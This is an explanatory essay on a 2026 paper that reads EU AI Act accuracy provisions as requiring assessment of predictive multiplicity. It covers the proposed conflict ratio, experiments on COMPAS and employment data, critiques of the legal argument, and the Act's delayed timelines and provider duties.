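None of these provisions mentions retraining or alternative models, but Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that the provisions are relevant to predictive multiplicity. They start from the European Commission's instruction to standards bodies, which defines accuracy as the ability to perform the intended task and warns against confusing it with statistical accuracy. They then read the references to specific persons as requiring developers to assess individuals as well as whole datasets.

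A provider can't test a system on applicants who have not yet applied. But it can train several models of similar accuracy and give them to the deployer, who can see whether they agree about each new applicant without knowing the right answer. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose the conflict ratio, the share of models that take the minority side:

conflict ratio = min(models that accept, models that reject) / all models

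If three of ten models reject an applicant, the ratio is 0.3, whether the deployed model is one of the three or one of the seven. The flip rate, by contrast, depends on which group the deployed model is in. The researchers recommend that deployers bring in human judgement when the ratio is high, or reconsider whether to use AI for the decision.

They also show that the calculation is practical for simple models. On the COMPAS data, an exhaustive search found over 2 million decision trees of comparable quality, and for 52% of cases at least two of the trees gave conflicting predictions. A set of only 500 trees, trained in the ordinary way with varied data and settings, produced conflicts on 44% of cases. Varying the data was essential, because many conflicts did not appear when all the models were trained on the same sample. A developer could not train hundreds of large language models, but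 it might fine-tune a few dozen from one base model and accept that this would underestimate the conflicts.

The legal argument is plausible but goes well beyond the text. Frohnapfel and colleagues leave out "or groups of persons" when they quote the two provisions. A provider could cite those words to argue that it complies by reporting accuracy for groups, such as applicants of different ages. The researchers also acknowledge that the Act gives no criteria for choosing which individuals to assess.

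Agreement among models is also a poor substitute for accuracy. If every model rejects a good applicant because they all learned the same prejudice, the conflict ratio is zero. And the ratio depends on which models count as comparable. In an experiment on employment data, the researchers included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which was 77.6% accurate. A provider could reasonably reply that such a model is not an equally good alternative, and that its disagreement gives an applicant little reason to complain.

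The duties are not yet in force. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, reports that the rules for high-risk systems embedded in products will apply from 2 August 2028.

Even under the reading that Frohnapfel and colleagues propose, deployers would receive the information, but the people they assess would not. Article 86 comes closest to serving those people. It gives anyone significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not explicitly require the explanation to mention what another model would have decided.

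Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. An employer that adapts an assistant to filter job applications could therefore be responsible for documenting its performance, even though only the underlying model's developer can retrain it from scratch. The employer could repeat its own fine-tuning and count how often the answers change, but it would depend on what the developer published for anything fixed in pretraining.
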